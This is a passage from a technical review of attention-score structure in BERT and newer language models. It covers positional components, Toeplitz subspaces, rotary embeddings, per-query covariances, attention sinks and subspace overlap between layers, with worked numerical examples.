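Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The positional part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains, including most of what is specific to a single token. Since the split uses only averages, it applies to any model, however it encodes position.

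In BERT, the positional parts had an estimated rank of 12.54 on one collection of web pages and 12.62 on Wikipedia text, averaged over layers. They therefore lie close to a space of about a dozen dimensions, out of the hundreds available. Their relative norm, which is their largest singular value divided by that of the complete vectors with $\mu$ subtracted, was 0.78 on the web pages and 0.76 on Wikipedia. Position therefore remains one of the strongest influences on BERT's vectors well beyond the input. The relative norm compares only the strongest direction of each set of vectors, so it does not mean that position makes up three quarters of the variation.

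A low rank limits how many positional patterns the heads can form. The 12 or 13 positional profiles and the constant contribution of $\mu$ make 13 or 14 in total. If all layers shared these profiles, the purely positional scores of every head would fit in at most 14 × 14 = 196 directions, even in BERT-large with its 384 heads. Sharing them is a demanding condition, and Song and Zhong report a weaker similarity, that the positional parts are similarly curved across layers.

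They also propose an explanation for local attention. In the models they studied, the positional parts change smoothly from one position to the next. Multiplying them by a head's weights generally preserves this smoothness, so the purely positional part of the scores, which is often the dominant part, is smooth too. If a row of scores peaks at the token itself, nearby tokens must also have high scores, and softmax turns these into local attention. In GPT-2, the positional part peaked at the token itself for more than 80% of positions in over 43% of heads.

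The argument explains why a peak has width, but not why it is located where it is. It also fits broad bands better than narrow stripes. To attend to the previous token but not the one before it, a head needs scores that change sharply over one position, which requires high frequencies. BERT may be better able to produce such sharp changes than the other models, since Song and Zhong found higher-frequency patterns in its positional parts. They suggest its different training as a possible reason.

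They also split GPT-2's scores into the same kinds of terms as the first-layer expansion, using the positional parts of deeper layers. In their examples, the position-position term produced attention to neighbouring tokens, while the non-positional parts produced attention to an earlier copy of the same word or to the word after that copy.

### A space of 255 dimensions

An $n \times n$ matrix has $2n - 1$ diagonals, and a Toeplitz matrix has one free number for each. The 128 × 128 Toeplitz matrices therefore form a 255-dimensional subspace of the 16,384-dimensional space of score matrices. If every head produced only Toeplitz matrices, the score covariance would have at most 255 non-zero eigenvalues, regardless of the texts, number of heads or model size.

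This is close to the numbers in the 2021 study, where 200 directions hold about 90% of BERT-base's energy and comparisons between layers use the leading 256. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Bhojanapalli and colleagues chose 200 and 256 as cut-offs rather than measuring them as dimensions, and two spaces with similar dimensions can still be different. No source found reports how much of the energy the Toeplitz matrices capture.

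The missing number would be easy to compute. Projecting a score matrix onto the Toeplitz space replaces each entry with the average of its diagonal, so the captured share of the energy is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=-(n-1)}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n-|k|}\big(\sum_i a_{i,i+k}\big)^2\Big]}{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2\Big]}$$

where the averages run over texts and heads, and the inner sum covers the entries of diagonal $k$. The calculation needs only sums along diagonals and no covariance matrix, so it would also be feasible at 512 tokens. Independent random scores with mean zero would give 255/16,384, or 1.6%. A result near 90% would show that the leading subspace is mostly a matter of distance between tokens.

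One reason to expect less than 100% is that BERT's attention also has strong vertical patterns, in which many tokens attend to the same one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes early heads that often attend to [CLS], middle heads that attend to [SEP] and deep heads that attend to full stops and commas. Such tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention. The Toeplitz projection captures little of a vertical pattern. If every token has a score of 1 for the first token and 0 for all others, the projection retains only 4.2% of the energy.

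The leading directions of the scores need not be the most visible patterns in a plot of attention weights, so the weights can look strongly vertical even though the leading eigenvectors are diagonal. One reason is that softmax exaggerates a single high score. Take a row of 128 scores in which [SEP] has a score of 6 and the other 127 alternate between 1 and −1. After softmax, [SEP] receives 67% of the attention, but its score accounts for only 22% of the sum of squared scores. The other 78% lies in a pattern that hardly affects where most of the attention goes. Another reason is that commas and full stops fall in different places in different texts, which spreads their vertical stripes over many directions, whereas a diagonal pattern stays in the same place in every text.

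### Models that rotate queries and keys

Most current language models, and newer encoders such as ModernBERT, have no position vectors to add. They use rotary position embedding, which divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating both vectors by the same angle would leave their dot product unchanged, so only the difference between the angles matters:

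$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key column vectors before rotation, and $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance $j-i$. The score still depends on the words through $q_i$ and $k_j$. If the same query and key occur at the same distance elsewhere in the passage, they give the same score.

In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the change using Toeplitz matrices. A model with position vectors adds a positional table to the comparison between words. Rotation instead multiplies the comparison by a Toeplitz matrix, entry by entry and separately for each frequency. A head's preference for a given distance can then vary in strength with the words, and there is no separate position-position term that appears in every text.

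Some heads in these models nevertheless produce almost fixed diagonals. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for heads that place at least 10% of their attention weight, on average, at one fixed distance. They used 500 passages of 6,000 tokens and found such heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all at distances below five. In each model, either the queries or the keys of these heads were almost the same for every token before rotation, with more than 90% of their squared singular values in a single component on average. If both are nearly constant, the score reduces to

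$$a_{ij} \approx \sum_l A_l \cos\big(\theta_l (i - j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

where $\theta_l$ are the rotation frequencies, and the strengths $A_l$ and phases $\varphi_l$ hardly change from token to token. This is the same sum of shifted cosines that wave-like position vectors give, reached by another route. In BERT, a head can form a diagonal by comparing position vectors. In these models, it can do so by ignoring what the tokens are and letting the rotation alone decide.

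Cheng and colleagues tested the formula by leaving some pairs unrotated. Removing high frequencies weakened the diagonals most and removing low frequencies weakened them least, as expected if narrow stripes need rapid change. Most of the heads kept more than half of their attention at the fixed distance even on random tokens. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) similarly explains that diagonals arise when both queries and keys vary little and rotation makes attention scores depend on distance.

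The two designs also differ in where they keep positional information. Song and Zhong's relative norm was 0.76 to 0.78 for BERT but only 0.07 to 0.21 for Llama 2, which uses rotation. Gu and colleagues removed the position vectors from individual layers of a small six-layer model and compared the effect with removing random vectors of equal length. Removing the position vectors did more harm when the model used only those, but when it also used rotation, the difference disappeared after the second layer. The task, finding the distance between two marked words, was artificial, but the result agrees with the low values for Llama 2. Diagonals in a newer model are therefore weak evidence about what causes BERT's. None of these studies computes a score covariance, so whether rotation makes the leading subspace larger or smaller remains untested.

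### Which patterns appear in current language models

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a separate image model for each of three code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on 72 million attention maps each. They used these image models to group the maps that each head produced on Java programs. They found diagonals, vertical lines and combinations of the two, as well as square-like structures that they had not seen described before. On random tokens, only a few recognisable structures remained. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that diagonals persisted, but they tested only heads already selected for a strong diagonal. The square-like structures depend on the input and repeat at varying scales, so a single set of fixed diagonals would describe them poorly.

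*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates four patterns in Gemma-3-4B: attention to the first token, attention of each token to itself, uniform attention, and scattered attention to a few tokens. Toeplitz scores could produce self-attention and uniform attention. They could also produce attention to the first token if they rise steadily with distance, because Gemma lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. They cannot produce scattered attention whose targets change with the text.

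Much of the attention in Mistral-7B is local, but few of its heads consist of one clean diagonal. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in the model into twelve types, using 2,048-token passages and excluding the share that goes to sinks, the tokens that absorb a head's surplus attention. The previous token receives 8.1% of the rest. The current token and the 64 before it together receive about half, while function words and similar tokens at least 65 places back receive 17.3%. Almost every head mixes several types, and in the median head the most common type accounts for less than a quarter.

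## Attention scores one query at a time

Softmax turns each row of a score matrix into attention weights separately, so a token's weights depend only on its own row. The global spectrum doesn't show whether individual rows already have low-dimensional structure or whether the concentration comes from regularities across rows. Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis for each query position.

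### The diagonal blocks of the score covariance

Write $r_i$ for row $i$ of a score matrix, which contains the 128 scores of the token at position $i$. The per-query covariance for that position is the 128 × 128 matrix

$$C_i = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i r_i^\top\big]$$

where the average runs over all inputs, layers and heads, again without subtracting the mean. There are 128 such matrices, one for each position from 0 to 127.

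The score covariance $C$ already contains the per-query covariances as its diagonal blocks. Flattening places the rows of a score matrix one after another, so $C$ divides into a 128 × 128 grid of blocks, where block $(i, j)$ is $\mathbb{E}[r_i r_j^\top]$. The per-query analysis omits the off-diagonal blocks, which hold 99.2% of the entries and describe how scores in one row vary with scores in another. It still accounts for all the energy, because the energy is the sum of the diagonal entries of $C$, which all lie in the diagonal blocks.

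The earlier two-token example shows what goes missing. There a head produces the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) on half of its inputs and the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) on the other half, so the two per-query covariances are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both have eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. Neither shows that the rows change together, so that whenever the first token attends to itself, the second does too. One global direction captures this joint pattern with an energy of 4. Describing it row by row takes two directions, each with an energy of 2.

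The smaller matrices are also much easier to compute and store. For inputs of 512 tokens, the score covariance has 69 billion entries, while the 512 per-query covariances have 134 million in total. The per-query analysis would therefore be practical at BERT's full input length.

### Spectra and eigenvectors of single rows

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found similar spectra at most query positions, with the energy mainly in the first eigenvalue. Positions 0 and 127, which hold [CLS] and [SEP], have flatter spectra and a smaller share of the total energy. BERT-large shows the same differences.

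The number of heads cannot explain this concentration. If the 144 heads of BERT-base ignored the text, their fixed patterns would span at most 144 of the 16,384 global directions, but their rows for a single query could span all 128 directions. A dominant first eigenvalue means either that most heads' rows are roughly positive or negative multiples of one profile, or that a few heads with very large scores outweigh the rest.

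The row-mean check described earlier shows that the dominant direction in a row is not always the one softmax ignores, in which all the row's scores rise and fall together. Cutting the first global eigenvector into its 128 rows gives one direction per row, so the best single directions for all the rows must together capture at least as much energy as that eigenvector. If those best directions were constant along the row, the row means would capture at least that much energy too, but they capture only about half of it.

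Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared the per-query eigenvectors with the global ones by putting the first eigenvector of each position into the corresponding row of a 128 × 128 table, and doing the same for the second to the fifth. The tables look much like the plots of the global eigenvectors, with their shifted diagonals. This is good evidence that the rows have similar profiles relative to their own positions, because the calculation treats each row separately and so doesn't force a stripe to continue from one row to the next. However, the tables don't show how strong each row is, since every eigenvector has length 1, and the sign of each row is arbitrary, since an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector.

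### One direction per row or directions for the whole matrix

Let $P(m)$ be the share of the total energy captured by the $m$ leading eigenvectors of each row, and $G(k)$ the share captured by the $k$ leading global eigenvectors. Keeping $m$ eigenvectors for each of 128 rows gives $128m$ directions, so Bhojanapalli and colleagues plotted $P(m)$ against $G(128m)$.

The per-query curve can never lie above the global one. Each per-query eigenvector can be written as a 128 × 128 table that is zero outside the row for its query. The resulting $128m$ tables are orthogonal, because those that use the same row contain eigenvectors of the same matrix and those that use different rows do not overlap. They therefore span a space of $128m$ dimensions, and no space of that dimension captures more energy than the one spanned by the leading $128m$ global eigenvectors.

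There is a lower limit as well. Cutting the $m$ leading global eigenvectors into rows gives each row $m$ profiles. Fitting every row separately with its own profiles is at least as accurate as fitting the whole matrix with a single set of coefficients. Together, the two limits give

$$G(m) \le P(m) \le G(128m)$$

If attention scores follow a purely Toeplitz pattern, $a_{ij} = s\,f(j-i)$, where only the strength $s$ changes between texts and heads, every row is $s$ times a shifted copy of the fixed profile $f$, cut off at the ends of the input. Each per-query covariance has one non-zero eigenvalue, and stacking the first eigenvectors reproduces the diagonals, with each row rescaled to length 1. The row-by-row description needs 128 directions, but the global description needs only one, because $s$ determines the entire matrix.

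Yet there is no gap between the two curves in this case, since both reach 100% at 128 directions. The table compares this case with three others, in which the quantities named in the first column vary independently, with mean zero and equal variance. The figures follow from the definitions and leave out the profiles that are cut off at the ends.

| What varies | One global direction, $G(1)$ | One direction per row, $P(1)$ | 128 global directions, $G(128)$ |
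|---|---|---|---|
| One strength for the whole matrix, with a fixed profile | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One strength per row, with a fixed profile | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| One strength per diagonal | 0.8% | 0.8% | 75% |
| Every score | 0.006% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

If rows vary independently and have equal spectra, the blocks off the diagonal of $C$ are zero and the gap disappears. The gap therefore measures how much more energy the directions capture by spanning several rows at once. A small part of it can also come from unequal spectra, because the per-query method gives every row the same number of directions. The gap can be small even when the rows are related. If a single strength scales the whole matrix, the rows are perfectly correlated, but one direction per row still captures all the energy.

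Bhojanapalli and colleagues report that the per-query directions capture most of the variation in the global scores. The first eigenvalue dominates in most rows, so BERT is far from the cases in which every diagonal or every score varies independently. The stripes in the leading global eigenvectors run through many rows, which suggests that the rows at least partly share one strength rather than each having their own. If the strengths were independent, a stripe's size and sign in one row would have no fixed relation to its size and sign in another. Because the per-query directions lose little of the variation, missing scores can be estimated row by row, which takes less computation than estimating them for the whole matrix.

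### [CLS] and [SEP] as queries

Positions 0 and 127 hold special tokens, but they are also at the ends of the input. Their position alone could make their rows weaker and their spectra flatter, as reported, whatever tokens they hold. Suppose each token has a score of 1 for each of its neighbours, all the scores in a matrix are multiplied by the same random sign, and independent noise then adds an energy of 1 to each row. A row in the middle has an energy of 3, and its first eigenvalue holds about two thirds of it. The first and last tokens have only one neighbour, so their rows have an energy of 2, and the first eigenvalue holds about half.

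BERT's input has another [SEP] between the two stretches of text, usually far from either end, so its rows could help separate the two explanations. If they also had a flat spectrum and little energy, the token would be responsible rather than its position. Bhojanapalli and colleagues group rows only by position, which mixes this [SEP] with ordinary words.

Research on attention weights does suggest that the tokens matter. Clark and colleagues found that when [SEP] is the query, more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP]. Unlike the distance between a token and its neighbours, the distance between the two [SEP]s varies from text to text. Suppose the last [SEP] gives equal scores to itself and the other [SEP], and zero to all other tokens. If the other [SEP] is equally likely to be at any of 50 positions, the first eigenvalue holds only 51% of the energy, and 49 others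 hold 1% each.

A row of scores can have low energy and still produce attention this concentrated, because softmax exaggerates high scores. If two tokens have scores of about 6.3 and the other 126 have scores of zero, the two together receive about 90% of the attention. The squared scores in that row add up to about 80, compared with 128 for a row in which every score is 1 or −1.

The evidence on [CLS] is more mixed. Clark and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.89 nats for attention from [CLS] in the last layer, which is as broad as equal attention to about 49 tokens. They attribute this to the next-sentence task, for which BERT uses the final [CLS] vector. But in most other layers the entropy was close to the average for all tokens, so broad attention in one layer is unlikely to explain a difference in scores pooled over all twelve layers.

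*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) points to a different reason. It estimates how much each token contributes to the [CLS] vector and finds that most of the context comes from around the first [SEP], where the two texts meet. The two tokens immediately before and after [SEP] contribute most. If [CLS] attends to this boundary, whose position varies between inputs, the positions of its high scores will vary too, and its row will need more directions. But the estimate measures total contributions to the vector, not the scores of individual heads.

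Ke and colleagues argued that the position of [CLS] should not be treated like that of a word, because local attention would bias [CLS] towards the first few words. In their modified BERT, they replaced the positional scores in the [CLS] row with one learned constant and those in the [CLS] column with another. Adding the same constant to every score in a row does not change the softmax, so the positional term no longer affects where [CLS] attends. The average GLUE score rose from 83.81 to 84.47, and the score on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, rose from 59.46 to 63.09. Because the experiment changed both the row and the column, the improvement could come from where [CLS] attends, from how much other tokens attend to it, or from both.

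### [CLS] and [SEP] as targets of attention

Most research on special tokens concerns how much attention they receive, which is recorded in the columns of the score matrix. The per-query covariances of positions 0 and 127 describe those positions' rows. If many tokens give the last [SEP] a high score, this adds energy to the last column of those tokens' rows, and so to their per-query covariances. A token can therefore receive a great deal of attention and still have a weak row of its own.

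[SEP] seems to be such a token. Clark and colleagues found that it receives over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice among 128 would receive only 1/64. They suggest that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do little when its function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to [SEP] also had very little effect on BERT's predictions.

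In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) report that BERT's attention favours [CLS] in the early layers and [SEP] in the later ones. Their measure of how strongly attention concentrates on such targets rises from 32% in the first layer to 77% in the last. They interpret the targets as fixed reference points that help the model relate tokens to one another, a more active role than a no-op.

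In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (December 2025), Halevi, Tzach and colleagues also examined targets, using BERT with an input length of 128. They found that attention in the final layers focuses on "sentence separators", by which they mean full stops and commas, not [SEP]. In a single text, this attention forms vertical lines. When they summed the weights over many texts, most of each head's attention instead lay on or next to the main diagonal, which is weak in any one text but always present. The same effect would help diagonal profiles lead the per-query spectra, although they studied weights rather than scores.

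In current decoder models, the first token usually receives the most attention. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by the average weight this token receives from all queries, which is again an average down a column. In Gemma-3-4B, removing the highest-scoring eighth of heads lowered average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests only from 64.8% to 64.1%. This fits the idea that such heads often do little, but the result depends on the task. In Qwen3-4B, removing the same share of heads lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 31.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

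These results cannot explain why BERT's [CLS] row is unusual. In a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* gives this restriction as a reason why the first token is such a stable target, since every query can attend to it. But when the first token is the query, it can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1, whatever its score. In BERT, [CLS] can attend to all 128 positions.

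## How subspace overlap is measured and what the layers share

The global directions come from pooling all 144 heads of BERT-base, so heads in different layers could use different directions even though there are few in total. To check this, Bhojanapalli and colleagues computed a separate score covariance for each layer and measured how much of its energy the leading global directions capture.

### The share of energy that a subspace captures

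Write the $k$ orthonormal directions of a subspace as the columns of a matrix $V$. Projecting a flattened score matrix $a$ onto the subspace keeps a squared length of $\|V^\top a\|^2$. The average of this quantity over heads and texts is $\mathrm{Tr}(V^\top C V)$, where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dividing by the total energy gives the subspace overlap:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(V^\top C V)}{\mathrm{Tr}(C)}$$

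Usually $V$ comes from one score covariance and $C$ from another. If $V$ holds the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $C$ itself, the overlap equals $C$'s cumulative energy at $k$, which is the most that any $k$ directions can capture.

Suppose a head produces this score matrix for a two-token input:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The flattened score matrix is (2, 1, 1, 2), with a squared length of 10. Its dot product with the direction $(1, 0, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, which squares to 8. This direction, in which each token attends to itself, therefore captures 80% of the energy. The other 20% comes from the scores of 1 that the two tokens have for each other.

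Neuroscientists use nearly the same ratio to compare brain activity in two conditions. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* divides by the most energy that any $k$ directions could capture, instead of by the total. The difference matters when a spectrum is flat. If a layer's own 256 leading directions hold 80% of its energy, an overlap of 76% means that the borrowed directions capture 95% of the energy that any 256 directions could. Bhojanapalli and colleagues allow for this by plotting each layer's own spectrum next to its overlap.

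The overlap also depends on $k$, the number of directions compared. Any two covariances overlap completely when $k$ equals the number of dimensions, but at $k = 1$ they can overlap poorly even if they use the same space. For example, if one layer has 60% of its energy in direction $u$ and 40% in direction $v$, and another has the reverse, the leading direction of each captures only 40% of the other's energy, while $u$ and $v$ together capture all of it.

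### Chance, asymmetry and the influence of large scores

A random 256-dimensional subspace captures 256/16,384 of the energy on average, or 1.6%. This holds for every score covariance because all orientations of the subspace are equally likely.

Two layers could easily exceed that baseline by sharing only one strong pattern, such as high scores for the first token. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses a stricter baseline. It draws random subspaces from the combined covariance of both conditions, which biases them towards directions in which the data vary strongly. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report no baseline of this kind for BERT.

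Overlap also depends on which covariance supplies the directions. Suppose layer A has 60% of its energy in direction $u$ and 40% in $v$, while layer B has all of its energy in $u$. Both layers have $u$ as their leading direction, so with $k = 1$, A's direction captures 100% of B's energy, but B's captures only 60% of A's. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* averages the two values to get a symmetric index.

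Heads with large scores dominate the overlap, as they do the score covariance. If one of a layer's 12 heads has scores ten times as large as the others', a subspace containing only that head's patterns has a 90% overlap with the layer. This weighting is partly reasonable, since a head whose scores are all near zero spreads its attention almost evenly. But heads with more energy do not reliably attend more sharply.

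### Principal angles and the projection kernel

Principal angles compare two subspaces without regard to energy. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. Two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the tilt between them.

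Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, combine the angles into one number. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases of two $k$-dimensional subspaces, the projection kernel is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The kernel is symmetric and runs from 0 to $k$. If both subspaces take their directions from one common orthogonal set, it simply counts the directions they share.

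A score covariance's overlap with $U$ equals the projection kernel divided by $k$ when the covariance has equal energy in each of the $k$ directions of $U'$ and none elsewhere. In general, overlap weights each direction in proportion to its energy, whereas the kernel gives the 256th direction the same weight as the first.

Yamagiwa and colleagues applied the kernel to learned weights rather than attention scores. In GPT-2 small, each of a head's weight matrices defines a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space of token vectors. The kernel compares the subspace an earlier head writes to with the subspace a later head reads from. It recovered known connections between heads more clearly than the older composition score, which gives more weight to directions that the weight matrices amplify. Across all pairs of heads, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.84 to 0.89,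 but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, it fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Weighting directions by strength can change which heads appear most closely related.

These results do not apply directly to BERT's score directions, because two heads can use different parts of the token vectors and still produce the same diagonal. But principal angles between the layers' leading score subspaces would show whether the layers agree beyond the few directions with most of the energy.

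### Spectra of the first, sixth and last layers

Let $C^l$ be the score covariance of layer $l$, averaged over that layer's heads only. Bhojanapalli and colleagues plotted the spectra of $C^l$ for layers 0, 5 and 11 of BERT-base. All three spectra are concentrated, more so in the later layers. They found the same trend in BERT-large and suggested that earlier layers may be more sensitive to the input.

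The number of heads gives a partial test of this suggestion. The fixed patterns of a layer's 12 heads span at most 12 directions, so the energy that depends on the text must be at least as large as the energy outside the layer's 12 leading directions. A flatter spectrum leaves more energy outside those directions and so raises this minimum, as the suggestion requires.

A concentrated spectrum, however, does not mean that a layer depends less on the text. If a head always produces the same diagonal pattern, but with a strength that varies around zero from text to text, its covariance has a single non-zero eigenvalue, yet all its energy depends on the text. BERT's later layers could respond to the input as much as its early ones, but along fewer directions.

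The heavy attention to [SEP] in layers 6 to 10 may also contribute, because high scores for the last [SEP] always fall in the same column, so a few directions can capture them.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues then projected the layer covariances onto the 256 leading global directions. This preserved most of each layer's spectrum, and they concluded that the principal components of the layers and of the whole network are very similar. They plot this result as curves but give no percentages.

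### Why a high average overlap is guaranteed

The global score covariance is the average of the layer covariances:

$$C = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} C^l$$

Let $V$ hold the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $C$, let $o_l$ be the overlap of layer $l$ with them, and let $w_l$ be that layer's share of the energy of all layers. Inserting the average into the definition of overlap gives

$$G(k) = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(V^\top C V)}{\mathrm{Tr}(C)} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, o_l, \qquad w_l = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(C^l)}{\sum_m \mathrm{Tr}(C^m)}$$

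The energy-weighted mean of the layer overlaps equals the global cumulative energy $G(k)$. In BERT-base, 200 global directions hold about 90% of the energy, so this mean must be about 90% or more at 256 directions, whether or not the layers share anything.

Each layer's overlap adds information beyond the mean. If all 12 layers had equal energy, one could lie entirely outside the global subspace and the mean could still be 92%. The published curves show that none of the plotted layers does. But even a high overlap for every layer doesn't prove that the layers resemble one another.

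A large enough global subspace can capture every layer completely even if the layers share no directions. For example, if 12 layers have equal energy and each spreads it evenly over 16 directions perpendicular to those of every other layer, the global score covariance has 12 × 16 = 192 non-zero eigenvalues. 256 global directions then capture all of each layer's energy, although no layer's directions capture any of another's.

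Shared and separate directions give different results when $k$ is small. If all 12 layers used the same 16 directions, the 16 leading global directions would capture 100% of each layer. If each layer used its own 16 directions, they would capture on average 16/192, or about 8%. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which each layer shares eight directions with all the others and has eight of its own. All the table's figures follow from the definitions.

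| Directions each layer shares with all others | Layer's own top 16 | Global top 16, average over layers | Global top 256 | All directions used by the other 11 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 of 16 | 100% | 54% | 100% | 50% |
| None | 100% | 8% | 100% | 0% |

Each layer contributes to the global score covariance, so projecting a layer onto the global directions partly compares it with itself. The last column avoids this by leaving that layer out of the average before the directions are computed.

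The argument also applies to real spectra, which are not flat. If 12 layers had equal energy, identical spectra and no directions in common, the $k$ leading global directions would be the $k/12$ leading directions of each layer. A layer's overlap at 256 would then equal the energy in its own top 21 directions. If those 21 directions hold clearly less energy than the measured overlap, the layers must share directions. Under the same assumptions, each layer's cumulative curve would rise 12 times as fast as the global one and reach about 90% by the 17th direction.

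Bhojanapalli and colleagues describe the layers' spectra as similar to the global spectrum. They also plot the overlap over a range of subspace dimensions, next to each layer's own spectrum, and find that the overlap stays close enough to that spectrum to preserve most of it. Both observations fit substantial sharing between layers much better than 12 separate subspaces. They don't establish how much any two layers share, because the study gives no values at small $k$ and no overlap between pairs of layers.

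### Similar heads in different layers

Much the same Google team soon compared layers directly. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, measured how similarly two heads attend on the same text. They compared attention weights, not scores. For weight matrices $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\alpha_{ij} - \alpha'_{ij}\big|$$

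The part after the minus sign is the total variation distance, averaged over rows. It is the fraction of attention that must move between tokens to turn one head's weights into the other's. If one head gives three tokens weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, then 0.43 of the attention has to move and the similarity is 0.57.

Attention heads have no natural order, so the third head of one layer may not correspond to the third head of the next. The team matched each head with the most similar head in the other layer and kept the same match for all texts. They averaged the results over 10,000 Wikipedia examples and studied BERT models with 12 and 24 layers, as well as an image model.

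Adjacent layers were the most similar. In the 24-layer BERT, which has 16 heads per layer, the best-matched head reached a similarity of about 0.8 with its partner in the previous layer. Twelve of the 16 heads scored about 0.6 or higher, and the least similar scored below 0.5. The team concluded that most heads in a layer compute attention similar to that in the layer before, while some compute something new.

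For comparison, they proved that two heads with independent random weights produce uncorrelated scores even when they receive the same token vectors. In trained models, a better baseline would be the similarity that results from attending to a common target such as [SEP]. Two heads that both put half of their attention on the same [SEP] have a similarity of at least 0.5, regardless of where the rest goes. Because BERT puts so much attention on [SEP], a value of 0.6 is modest evidence that two heads perform the same function. Choosing the best of 16 possible partners also raises the values.

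This similarity and subspace overlap measure different things. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the next have a similarity close to zero, but two layers that both contain one head of each kind can have identical score subspaces. Two heads can also have identical attention weights but different scores, because adding a constant to a row of scores doesn't change its softmax. The matched heads therefore support the claim that adjacent layers have patterns in common, but they don't provide the missing subspace overlaps.

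The team also trained models that reuse attention weights across layers. In one version of BERT-base, layers 2 to 7 copied all their attention weights from layer 1. This version predicted masked words with 68.97% accuracy, compared with 68.91% for the ordinary model. It scored 85.27% on MNLI, compared with 85.32%, and 78.74 on a question-answering test that includes unanswerable questions, compared with 79.53. Six of the 12 layers evidently do not need their own attention patterns. But these models were trained with the restriction in place, so the result does not show that the layers of an ordinary BERT are interchangeable.

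### Sharing attention between layers in current models

Recent research on sharing between layers mostly aims to make decoder models faster on long inputs. A common method is sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected earlier tokens. If neighbouring layers would select the same tokens, the model can compute the selection in one layer and reuse it in the others.

Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Kascade*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B on passages averaging 2,300 tokens. They took the 256 tokens that receive the most attention in one layer, then divided the attention a later layer gives them by the most that any 256 tokens receive in that later layer. The result was above 98% for most pairs of nearby layers. This ratio has the same form as the neuroscientists' version of subspace overlap, with tokens in place of directions. Some of the agreement may come from tokens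 that attract attention in nearly every layer, such as the first token and the most recent ones.

The measure averages attention over all the heads in a layer, which hides differences between heads. Deshmukh and colleagues let only 5 layers of a reasoning model choose tokens for all 32. On competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 50.4% with full attention, 47.9% when each head was matched with its closest counterpart, and 41.3% when all heads in a layer shared a single selection. On a broader set of long-input tasks, the single selection scored slightly higher than head matching, at 45.7 compared with 45.0. They also report that sharing the full attention weights, rather than only the choice of tokens, reduced accuracy.

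Other work also suggests that matching heads matters. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) adds small learned networks that align the heads of adjacent layers. With a two-layer alignment network, the model solved 26.8% of the GSM8K problems. With a correction added to the shared weights instead, it solved 6.1%. *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) summarises this finding as showing that direct sharing between adjacent layers is ineffective without alignment. *Q Cache* (2026) groups adjacent layers with similar attention in models that process images and text, and lets more than half of the layers reuse the attention pattern of the first layer in their group. It limits group size because similarity declines with distance between layers.

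*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong et al., 2026) studied a 47-layer model in which every layer has an indexer, a small component that selects 2,048 tokens for each query. On inputs of 200,000 tokens, adjacent layers shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens, while early and late layers shared 40% or less. Random selections would share about 1%. The layers formed blocks with similar selections, separated by a few layers where the selection changed sharply.

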